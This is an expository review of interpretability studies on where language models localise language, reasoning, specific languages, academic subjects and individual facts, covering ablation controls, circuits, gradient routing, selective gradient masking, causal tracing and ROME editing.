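Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) raise the main objection to the language result in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*. Some units in language models, known as outliers, have activations up to 20 times larger than those of other units in the same layer. Even storing their values less precisely can ruin a model's performance. Hanna and colleagues argue that a method based on differences in activation is likely to select these units because their activations are so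 large, and that removing them would harm any ability.

However, large activations alone don't give a unit a high t. If all the activations of the unit in the earlier example were 20 times larger, the difference between its averages and the spread of its values would also be 20 times larger, so t would still be 2.7. An outlier is selected only if it responds reliably more to sentences than to non-words. This is quite possible, since the two kinds of input differ in many ways, including how common their tokens are.

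The random controls would not reveal the problem. If 12 of the 131,072 units were outliers, a random 1% sample would contain 0.12 of them on average, so most samples would contain none.

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, measured what outliers do in the last layer of eight models. They defined an outlier as a coordinate whose typical activation is among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer. Setting 12 such coordinates to zero in Llama-3-8B cut its accuracy at predicting the next word from 49.2% to 41.8%. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, zeroing 38 cut accuracy from 49.9% to 32.2%. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. But in two models, removing the outliers lowered accuracy by less than half a point.

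Macocco and colleagues also found that in most of the models these outliers serve to favour frequent words. When they kept only the 12 outliers in Llama-3-8B, the model mostly predicted commas, brackets and words such as "in" and "and". An outlier can therefore help to produce language, so finding outliers among the language units would not show that those units play no part in it.

Other units seem to be needed for every kind of task. According to *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), masking three neurons in a 72-billion-parameter model made it fail at tasks in many domains. A large effect from masking a few units is therefore weak evidence that they form a specialised system.

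Hanna and colleagues also object to setting units to zero. A unit's value might always lie between 49 and 51. Such a unit carries little information about the input, but later layers have adapted to receiving about 50. Zeroing the unit gives them a value that never occurs in normal use, so the resulting errors are weak evidence of what the unit represents.

AlKhamissi and colleagues concede an important difference between their models and the brain. Removing the language units leaves a model unable to understand its input, so it fails every task presented in words. A person with damage to the language network can still solve a problem shown in pictures or symbols, but these models receive only text. They would therefore be expected to fail at other tasks after either the loss of a language system or general damage.

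### Circuits for ten tasks

Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits instead. A circuit is a small set of connections between attention heads and MLPs that is enough to perform a task even when the rest of the network receives activations from a different input. They studied ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five "formal" tasks tested the form of language, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet". Five "functional" tasks required more than that, such as naming a country's capital or tracking which object is in which box.

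For the first of these tasks, the replacement activations came from "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". With m as the intact model's score, m_C as its score when only the circuit receives the original input, and m_∅ as its score when every part receives the altered input, the circuit's faithfulness is

F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

If these scores are 0.9, 0.66 and −0.7, then F = 1.36/1.6 = 0.85. Hanna and colleagues added connections in order of estimated importance until F reached at least 0.85. The resulting circuits contained, on average, about 0.7% to 3% of a model's connections, depending on the task.

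The study compared circuits by overlap and transfer. Overlap is the intersection over union (IoU) of the circuits' connections. Transfer is the faithfulness of one task's circuit when it is used for another task.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

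The overlaps are above chance, since two random circuits each containing 2% of the connections would overlap by about 0.01. But formal tasks share barely more connections with each other than with functional tasks, which is evidence against a single set of parts handling all formal language.

Transfer shows a clearer division. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits performed them best, the five formal tasks formed their own group. The division became stronger when they built circuits from whole components or single neurons instead of connections. Transfer can differ from overlap because a few shared connections may account for most of a circuit's performance, while overlap counts every connection equally. Even so, a typical formal circuit recovers only 11% of the model's performance on another formal task.

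Every circuit also included all of the model's MLPs, and the connections common to all tasks ran mostly between MLPs, from the early layers to the late ones. Damage to this shared core could harm grammar, factual recall and reasoning together, but a test of language alone would not show that the damage was general.

Posing every task in words did not fully explain the overlap. Hanna and colleagues added two tasks with no linguistic content, sums written in symbols and the repetition of random tokens. The circuits for these tasks still had an average overlap of 0.09 with those for formal tasks.

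### Different kinds of agreement

A narrower version of the localiser gives more positive results. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences instead of sentences and non-words. They tested seven models on 67 grammatical phenomena, with 1,000 pairs per phenomenon, and again kept the top 1% of units.

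The selection was stable when the researchers split the pairs for one phenomenon into halves and chose units from each half separately: the two sets shared between 63% and 95% of their units. In a control, they used only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical". The overlap fell to 1.03%, about what would be expected by chance. It would have been high if the t-test picked the same outliers whatever the contrast, so the control counts against the simplest form of the outlier objection. It does not count against the possibility that some outliers respond to a real difference between conditions.

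Some units served several kinds of agreement: between subject and verb ("the keys are"), between determiner and noun ("these keys"), and between a pronoun and the person it refers to ("Katherine … herself"). Phenomena from different kinds of agreement shared 15 to 23% of their units on average, but they shared only 6 to 8% with other parts of grammar. No unit was selected for all 67 phenomena. The evidence points to shared units for agreement, but not for syntax as a whole.

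The agreement units aren't purely syntactic. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning without breaking the grammar. The units selected by this contrast overlapped by 13.3% with the agreement units, only slightly less than different kinds of agreement overlapped with each other. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to unexpected words in general. Many agreement units also depend on the language. In a multilingual Gemma model, agreement phenomena in English and Russian shared about 10% of their units, and those in English and Chinese about 2%.

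Zeroing the units for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by 7.6 points on average, ranging from 0.8 in a DeepSeek model to 20.9 in Gemma. Zeroing random units lowered it by 1.7 points on average. When 5% of units were removed, accuracy fell by 15.2 points for the selected units and 12.7 for random ones, so most of the damage at that level was no longer specific to the selected units.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated the test with what they call mean ablation. Accuracy fell by 7.9 points when they ablated the selected units and by 5.8 when they ablated random ones. They replaced every removed unit with the same number, the average over all units in all layers, so the problem with zeroing remains. In five of the seven models that number was almost zero, and a unit that normally stays near 50 would still receive a value far outside its range. Replacing each unit with its own average would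 avoid this.

Several groups have asked whether damaged models make the same kinds of errors as people with aphasia, the loss of language after brain injury. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026), removing components linked to one type of aphasia mainly reduced the amount of output and how informative it was, while removing those linked to another more often made the output incoherent or irrelevant. Random removals of the same size had less systematic effects. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that targeted removals can isolate particular language functions, but the resulting patterns of impairment were highly entangled. The match with patients is limited, since *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found the same symptoms in models and people but in very different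 combinations.

### Controls for general damage

To show that a set of units is a language system, and not just something the whole model depends on, an experiment would need four controls:

- tasks that need little or no language but that the intact model performs well above chance, such as sums written in symbols or the copying of random tokens;
- comparison units from the same layers with similarly large activations, so that both sets contain about as many outliers;
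- replacement values that the units take on other real inputs, instead of zero;
- a second set of units, equal in number, whose removal harms another ability and spares language, because otherwise language might simply be the more fragile of the two.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, came close to meeting all four. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning (mathematics, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They paired each problem with a version that had a different correct answer, such as 86 + 15 with 86 + 16. They scored every MLP neuron by multiplying how much its activation differed between the versions by how strongly the model's preference for the right answer depended on that activation. They kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task,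 which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

On average, tasks shared 12.9% of these neurons with tasks in the same domain and 3.0% with tasks in different domains. Han and colleagues then ran the model on one task while setting the neurons selected for another task to the values they would have had on the alternative version of the problem it was working on. The table shows the average fall in accuracy.

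| Neurons selected for | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

General damage would have caused large falls in both columns. The damage was also selective in both directions, since removing formal reasoning neurons did little harm to language. Han and colleagues did not match neurons for activation size, but all four sets passed the same test of importance. Outliers that every task relied on should therefore have appeared in all four sets, and removing any set should have harmed every domain.

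Swapping in values from the alternative problem leaves a neuron unchanged if it responds the same way to both problems, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, even if the model relies on it to process either sum. This could make language neurons look irrelevant to arithmetic. However, setting neurons to zero or to their average gave similar results, and neither method has this weakness.

Shared vocabulary might also have produced the groups, since social tasks mention people and physical tasks mention objects. To test this, Han and colleagues analysed GPT-2, an older and much smaller model that performs no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. Similar wording alone therefore does not seem to explain why the larger models separate them.

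After losing language neurons, the larger models made grammatical errors but could mostly still reason, whereas the models in the earlier study could no longer do any task given in words. The two groups removed different things. AlKhamissi and colleagues zeroed coordinates of the residual stream that distinguish sentences from non-words. Han and colleagues scored neurons only at the last token before the answer, and six of their eight language tasks test grammar. Their method may therefore favour neurons used to produce the right form of the next word over those used to understand the question.

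## Neurons for particular languages, code and academic subjects

Han and colleagues found that language and reasoning rely on largely separate neurons in large models. A model might also have neurons for narrower categories, such as individual languages (Spanish or Chinese) or academic subjects (biology or history). Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, used the same method to look for both kinds and got nearly opposite results for languages and subjects.

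### Four kinds of text and four groups of subjects

Researchers tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, which have 939,008 MLP neurons in total. They used two sets of categories. The first was English prose, code, Spanish and Chinese, and the second was exam questions in English on quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science.

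For each neuron, they averaged the size of its activation over the texts in a category, ignoring the sign. If M_d is this average for category d, the neuron's share for d is

share_d = M_d / (M₁ + M₂ + M₃ + M₄)

A neuron with an average activation of 0.1 on English, 0.2 on code, 0.1 on Spanish and 1.6 on Chinese has a Chinese share of 1.6/2.0 = 80%. A neuron with no preference has a 25% share for each category. Armstrong and colleagues set the threshold for strong selectivity at 60%, where a neuron is 4.5 times as active on one category as on the average of the other three.

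To keep outliers from causing general damage, Armstrong and colleagues set aside the 0.1% of neurons with the highest average activity across the categories. For each category, they then zeroed the 2% of neurons with the highest shares and compared the result with zeroing equally many random neurons:

damage = loss without the category's neurons − loss without random neurons

The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If p falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the loss on that token rises by 2.3. For the exam questions, the measure is the fall in accuracy instead of the rise in loss. The table gives the range across the three models.

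| | Languages and code | Exam subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a share above 60% | 0.65 to 1.14% | None |
| Average damage to the matching category | 1.82 to 3.37 (loss) | 0.121 to 0.181 (accuracy, from 0 to 1) |
| Average damage to other categories | −0.060 to 0.006 (loss) | 0.031 to 0.076 (accuracy, from 0 to 1) |

The largest effect was on Chinese in Mistral-7B. Removing the model's Chinese neurons raised its loss on Chinese by 8.58, which means the typical probability it gave the correct token fell by a factor of about 5,300. Its loss on English rose by 0.013.

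For 99% of neurons, the largest subject share was below 39%, yet a linear probe identified the subject of an exam question with over 85% accuracy. A probe can add up slight preferences from many neurons, so a thousand neurons that each respond slightly more to biology can together identify a biology question reliably, even though none of them specialises in biology.

Armstrong and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they call the damage from removing subject neurons flat across subjects. Accuracy fell up to 2.4 times as much on the matching subject as on the others, although removing the elementary-science neurons harmed every subject. They also tested only four broad groups of subjects, and only MLP neurons. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing a small set of attention heads can take away a chosen capability, so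 a subject could still be localised in components other than MLP neurons.

Armstrong and colleagues also stress that the neuron sets for different languages hardly overlap, with an IoU of at most 0.003, compared with about 0.01 for random sets of this size. But the formula itself keeps overlap low, because a neuron's shares add up to 100% and a high share for Chinese leaves little for Spanish. Most of the exam-subject sets overlapped just as little.

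### Code neurons and mathematics

Armstrong and colleagues also gave the damaged models 150 school mathematics problems written in English. The table shows the percentage they solved.

| Neurons removed | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
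| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Removing code neurons lowered scores by 16 to 24 points more than removing random ones did. Differences of a few points mean little with so few problems. Qwen even scored higher without the random neurons.

The models may reuse for mathematics what they learned from code. Or the name "code neuron" may be too narrow, because the shares compare only English, Spanish, Chinese and code. Suppose a neuron averages 0.1 on each of the three languages and 0.7 on both code and mathematics. Its code share is 0.7/1.0 = 70%, but would be 0.7/1.7 = 41% if mathematics were a fifth category. Such a neuron might simply respond to digits and symbols.

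In Llama, removing the English neurons also lowered the score by 13 points more than random removal did, and removing the Chinese neurons lowered it by 10 points more. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the Chinese effect to Chinese mathematics in the training data, but they assumed the amount rather than measuring it. The explanation fits Qwen poorly, because that model lost only 1.3 points even though the Chinese company Alibaba presumably trained it on plenty of Chinese mathematics.

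### Position within and across layers

Armstrong and colleagues asked whether specialised neurons sit next to one another because the answer could matter for compression. Some compression methods store weights at lower precision in groups that cover 128 neighbouring neurons, and a group without specialised neurons might be safer to compress. They found no such group in any of the models. The specialised neurons were interleaved with the others throughout each layer.

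This is to be expected, because the numbering of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. If 12% of neurons are specialised, the lowest density they report, and their positions are random, the chance that 128 in a row are all unspecialised is 0.88¹²⁸, or about 8 in 100 million. Armstrong and colleagues suggest renumbering the neurons to group the specialised ones together, which would make compression easier.

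Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the final layers, while English and code neurons were spread evenly across layers. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, had found language neurons at both ends of Llama-2-70B: about 7,000 in the second layer, about 100 in each of layers 5 to 47, and over 1,000 in each of the last four. They suggest that the early layers convert each language into a shared form and the last layers convert it back. Armstrong and colleagues think instruction tuning may have removed the early group from their models, but the two studies also used different models and different ways of choosing neurons, which could explain the different results.

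### Preferring a language and being needed for it

Tang and colleagues chose neurons by how often they were active. For each neuron, they measured the fraction of tokens in each language that gave it a positive activation, then rescaled these fractions to add up to 1. With p_k as the rescaled fraction for language k, the neuron's language activation probability entropy is

LAPE = −Σ p_k · ln p_k

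Suppose a neuron is active on 56% of Chinese tokens, 7% of French tokens and 7% of Spanish tokens. Rescaled to sum to 1, these fractions are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and LAPE is 0.64. If the neuron were equally active on all three languages, LAPE would be ln 3, or 1.10. Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, leaving out those that were rarely active in every language.

In Llama-2-70B this gave about 23,000 neurons, with between 4,980 and 6,154 for each language except English, which had only 836. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) also found the fewest neurons for English across several models, probably because English dominates the training data, so neurons used for English are also used for much else.

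Zeroing one language's neurons raised the loss mostly on that language. Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade the model's written answers out of 10. The average grade for Chinese fell from 4.30 to 2.46 when the Chinese neurons were zeroed, but only to 4.18 when random neurons were zeroed instead. With the Chinese neurons zeroed, the model answered one Simplified Chinese question in a mix of Traditional characters and English.

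In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) object that a neuron can activate mainly for one language without being necessary for processing it. They tested the smaller Llama-2-7B on multiple-choice questions. Removing the neurons selected by LAPE for Chinese lowered accuracy on Chinese questions from 34.7% to 34.1%, while removing random neurons lowered it to 31.7%. Removing the LAPE neurons for Vietnamese slightly raised accuracy on Vietnamese questions.

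Their alternative traces each output backwards through the network and estimates how much every neuron contributed to it. It then selects neurons whose contributions are concentrated in a few strong cases for one language. Removing the Vietnamese neurons chosen this way cut accuracy on Vietnamese questions from 37.2% to 22.3%, below the 25% expected from guessing, but it also cut accuracy on English questions from 45.8% to 35.2%. Removing the Chinese neurons chosen this way did less harm to Chinese than removing random neurons.

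Le and Li combine the two requirements in a score. If Δ is the fall on the target language, Δ_other the largest fall on any other language and S the original accuracy,

precision = Δ / (Δ + Δ_other), recall = Δ / S

and the score is 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall). For Vietnamese, precision is 14.9/(14.9 + 10.6) = 0.58 and recall is 14.9/37.2 = 0.40, which gives 0.47. LAPE's scores on the multiple-choice tests were at most 0.03.

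Choosing neurons by activity does not always fail. Armstrong and colleagues also chose this way and caused severe damage, but they removed 2% of a model's neurons for each language, about nine times the proportion that Tang and colleagues removed for Chinese. The tests also differ, since a multiple-choice question requires the model to understand the language but not to write in it. Le and Li also tested written answers and again found little effect from LAPE neurons, but their intact model scored only 1.9 to 3.2 out of 10, so its score could not fall far.

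Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tested how much the choice of method matters across 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They first ranked neurons by activation times gradient, which estimates how much the loss would change if the neuron were removed. Removing the top Chinese neurons harmed the models' Chinese significantly more than their English in all 17 models, but removing the top English neurons harmed English significantly more than Chinese in only five.

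Wu and colleagues then ranked neurons in nine of the models by the difference in activation between the two languages. With this ranking, the effect was significant for Chinese in seven models and for English in seven. They describe this as a reversal, although the gap between the languages seems to have disappeared rather than reversed. Each test used only 12 sentences per language. Under both rankings, most models have some neurons that matter more for one language than for the other. The claim that only Chinese has a location depends on how the neurons are ranked.

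### Whether separate data make separate neurons

Armstrong and colleagues attribute their contrast between languages and subjects to the training data. They propose that, because Chinese and English text consist mostly of different tokens, updates from Chinese text change one group of weights and leave those for English largely alone. Billions of such updates would then produce Chinese neurons. Questions about biology and physics share most of their words and grammar, so their updates would change the same weights. On this hypothesis, separate neurons form only where the training data already use different tokens.

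Several findings are consistent with similar languages sharing more neurons. Tang and colleagues found that about 25% of Chinese and Japanese neurons were shared, and the two languages have many characters in common. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between related languages than between unrelated ones. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) found that, for some programming languages, LAPE failed to identify neurons whose removal hurt that language most. Programming languages also have many symbols and keywords in common.

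Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They rewrote Hindi, Chinese and other languages in the Latin alphabet and ran LAPE again. The neurons for the two versions of a language typically had an overlap below 0.3. Shuffling the words within each sentence, which keeps the tokens but breaks the grammar, had much less effect on which neurons LAPE selected. These "language" neurons therefore depend more on the written form of the text than on the language. Yet the neurons for the rewritten text had almost no overlap with those for English, so a common alphabet isn't enough to make languages share neurons.

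The neurons that Han and colleagues found for social and physical reasoning are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because both sets of problems were in ordinary English. Han and colleagues chose neurons by their effect on the answer and studied much larger models, and either difference might explain why they found a division that Armstrong and colleagues did not. Training can also make models separate languages less. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) found that models' early layers partly lost information about which language they were processing as training went on.

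All these studies examined data that others had chosen, so none could show that token overlap is the cause. One could test this directly by training several small models on the same text and varying only the overlap. For example, biology articles could have their own copy of the vocabulary, so that "cell" is one token in biology and a different token everywhere else. If the hypothesis is right, biology neurons should appear, and they should fade as the two vocabularies merge. The reverse test would be to encode two languages with the same small set of tokens and check whether their neurons become less separate.

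### Choosing a location before training

Instead of searching a trained network, a designer can decide in advance where a topic will go. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by controlling which weights learn from which data. Training normally computes a gradient for every weight, which tells the optimiser how to change that weight to reduce the loss. Gradient routing blocks or weakens some of these signals, depending on the example. It replaces an activation a with

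m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no gradient back. The sum equals a whatever m is, so the network's output doesn't change. With m = 1, learning proceeds as usual. With m = 0, the example sends no learning signal back through that activation.

In a small demonstration, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuild the images from those numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the last 16. A separate decoder that received only the last 16 numbers could rebuild 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same image for every example of 0 to 4.

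They also gave a feature its own coordinate in the residual stream, where coordinates normally have no special status. While training a language model with 303 million parameters, they restricted updates from the token "California" to the first coordinate in layers 6 to 18. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that coordinate included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", whose updates they had not restricted.

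Cloud and colleagues call this spread to related material "absorption". Their explanation is that once the chosen place contains a useful feature, the network uses it on related text too. This reduces the error on that text, so there is less pressure to learn the same feature elsewhere. Absorption matters in practice because labels are rarely complete.

Deleting a routed location can still worsen a model's performance on unrelated text. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related tokens to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The effect became specific to virology only after brief repair training on ordinary text. When they then retrained the model on two virology documents, its loss was still 0.18 above the original model's on virology text, but only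 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

### Selective gradient masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) attribute some of the trouble to masking activations. If y = w·a, the update to w depends on the value of a, which the mask leaves unchanged, so w can still learn from text that should not affect it. Blocking the gradient at a also disturbs the updates to earlier layers.

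Their method, selective gradient masking, acts on the gradients of the weights instead. It reserves a few attention heads and MLP neurons in each layer for the target topic and treats each of three kinds of training text differently.

| Training text | Weights used to make the prediction | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target topic | All | Reserved only |
| Labelled as other topics | All except reserved | All except reserved |
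| Unlabelled | All | All |

Suppose a target text gives a reserved weight a gradient of 0.4 and an ordinary weight a gradient of −0.6. With a simple optimiser and a step size of 0.1, the two weights would normally change by −0.04 and +0.06. The mask sets the second gradient to zero, so only the reserved weight changes. After training, setting all the reserved weights to zero removes the topic.

Shilov and colleagues first tried to isolate Spanish in a model with 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons for Spanish. They also left some of the Spanish unlabelled, to imitate a classifier that misses some of it. With 1% unlabelled, the model was almost as bad at Spanish as one trained without any. It was about as good at English as a model trained on filtered data for 80% as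 long.

To measure how much Spanish reached the ordinary weights, they compared the result with normal training:

leakage = Spanish tokens a normal model needs for the same Spanish loss / unlabelled Spanish tokens

With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the reserved weights were deleted, its Spanish was as good as a normal model's after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was 0.965/144, or about 0.7%. Filtering the data instead gives 100% leakage by definition, because every missed token goes into normal training. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. Gradients from unlabelled Spanish mainly updated the reserved weights, which also supported the absorption account.

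### Biology, and what its removal costs

The second experiment used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. Shilov and colleagues compared their method with a weak filter, which removed biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They expressed each loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means that a normal model would reach the same loss with 38% less computation than its full training run used.

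| Method | Biology | Related subjects | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Masking removed the most biology while keeping more of the related subjects than the strict filter did. Its penalty on everything else was about 5%. The filters have negative penalties there because the computation they save is used on more text about other subjects.

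Before deletion, the model already had a penalty of 85% on biology, so it had never learned the subject well. The 99% therefore doesn't show that deletion removed a full knowledge of biology from the reserved weights. A looser version reserved 256 neurons per layer and let biology text update some shared weights. Deletion raised its penalty on biology from 30% to 88%. That version is the better example of knowledge stored in weights that can be deleted, though it removes the subject less completely.

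Shilov and colleagues also tested how quickly each model relearned biology by training it on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it matched a normal model's biology loss. A model altered after training by a standard unlearning method, which disrupts its internal response to biology, needed 13 million biology tokens. The masked model and the strictly filtered model each needed 92 million, and the weakly filtered model needed 85 million. Among models that started with equal general ability, masking performed about as well as the weak filter. The masked model's biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the knowledge was only shallowly removed.

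Routing has since worked at a larger scale. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added small removable modules to every MLP in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on a topic always updated that topic's module but only sometimes updated the shared weights. Across these model sizes, removing modules had nearly the same effect as never training on those topics, and the separation improved as the models grew.

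Roland and colleagues' 800-million-parameter model could also run with several modules switched on at once. When they labelled only half of its training text, its performance on removed topics matched that of a normal model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering. Even 60% leaves a good deal of ability, because much of what helps to predict a virology paper is general English. They did not test whether the separation remains after instruction tuning.

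Virology and nuclear physics are written in ordinary scientific English, and the general training text also included scientific papers. A network can therefore have separable parts for such subjects even though their vocabulary overlaps with other text. This supports one step of Armstrong and colleagues' explanation, that updates to different weights produce separate neurons. It leaves open whether differences between tokens are what makes updates fall on different weights in ordinary training.

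## Where language models keep facts about people and places

A topic such as biology or virology covers thousands of facts. Researchers have also tried to find where a model keeps a single fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. To complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" correctly, a network has to perform several tasks, possibly in different parts.

| Job | In the example | What removing the part should damage |
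|---|---|---|
| Recognising the subject | Joining "Space", "Need" and "le" into one landmark | Every fact about the Space Needle |
| Storing the fact | Supplying Seattle as its location | This fact, however one asks about it |
| Routing | Carrying the city from the name to the end of the prompt | Many facts of the same kind |
| Reading out | Raising the probability of the word "Seattle" | Many prompts with the answer "Seattle" |

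Removing any of these parts could make the model answer wrongly, so an ablation is weak evidence that a part stores a fact unless it also shows what else goes wrong.

### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed causal tracing, a form of activation patching for finding the activations that carry a fact. The method uses three kinds of run.

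1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt and the researchers save every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's name before the first layer, so the model can no longer tell what the prompt is about.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer, and let the rest of the network continue from there.

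They repeat the third run for each token and layer. If P is the probability of the right answer,

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(corrupted, one activation restored) − P(corrupted)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports that, for the Space Needle prompt, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring an activation raised that probability to 0.4, the indirect effect would be 0.399, or 43% of the total effect.

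Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring one state of the residual stream had a large effect at the end of the prompt in the last layers, where the answer has to be just before the model outputs it, and at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers. The effect at the subject's name peaked at layer 15, where the average indirect effect was 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of what the noise had removed.

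Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 also restores what earlier layers added to it, so this result does not mean that layer 15 stores the facts. To separate the contributions, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLPs or attention alone. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last token of the name, the MLPs' effect peaked at 6.6 points, for a window centred on layer 17, while attention's peaked at 1.6. The method can therefore identify a broad range of MLPs, but not a single one within it.

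A further test supports a role for those MLPs. Meng and colleagues restored an early state but held the MLPs at that token to their corrupted outputs. The early state then lost its effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. The middle MLPs therefore seem to turn a representation of the name into something later layers can use. They propose that these MLPs recall the subject's properties and that attention in higher layers copies those properties to the end of the prompt.

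Some individual cases differ from the averages. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", not the last word of the name. For one musician, no group of MLPs within the name had much effect, and the model seemed to predict "piano" from the word "performing" in the prompt.

### Editing a fact

If middle MLPs store facts, changing their weights should change the facts the model produces. Meng and colleagues tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats an MLP's second weight matrix, W, as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is the vector of hidden activations that the MLP computes at the end of the subject's name, and the value Wk is the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream.

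To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME averages the key over several texts that end in "Space Needle". It then searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris", and changes W so that this key produces that value:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)·uᵀ / (uᵀk), where u = C⁻¹k

The matrix C describes which hidden activations tend to occur together in ordinary text. It helps to keep the change from disturbing other memories.

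An edit can also change the output for subjects whose keys are similar to the edited one. Suppose there are two hidden activations, C can be ignored, and W returns each key unchanged. If we want the key (1, 0) to produce (0, 1), the formula changes W from rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) to rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The key (1, 0) now gives (0, 1), and the key (0, 1) still gives (0, 1). But the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with the edited one, used to give (0.6, 0.8) and now gives (0, 1.4).

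ROME worked well on 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL. The new answer became more probable than the true one in all but a handful of cases, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, the true answer remained more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits generalised best around layer 18, close to the peak found by tracing, which Meng and colleagues took as confirmation that middle-layer MLPs store facts. The edits work in one direction only, so changing the model's answer about where the Space Needle is does not change its answer about which landmark stands in Seattle.

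That agreement between tracing and editing compares averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues asked whether it holds for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, and then used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers. With p as the probability of the new, false answer, they measured success by

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

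An edit that raises p from 0.2 to 0.8 scores 0.75, because p rose by 0.6 out of a possible 0.8. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in this score, and adding each fact's tracing result raised that to 94.8%. Facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to edit at layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in this model (a correlation of −0.13). At most layers, trace strength had almost no relationship with the score.

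This is partly because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But tracing did hardly better where scores varied more. Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers, and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points to the variance explained. It helped most clearly when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name, a task that closely resembles tracing itself.

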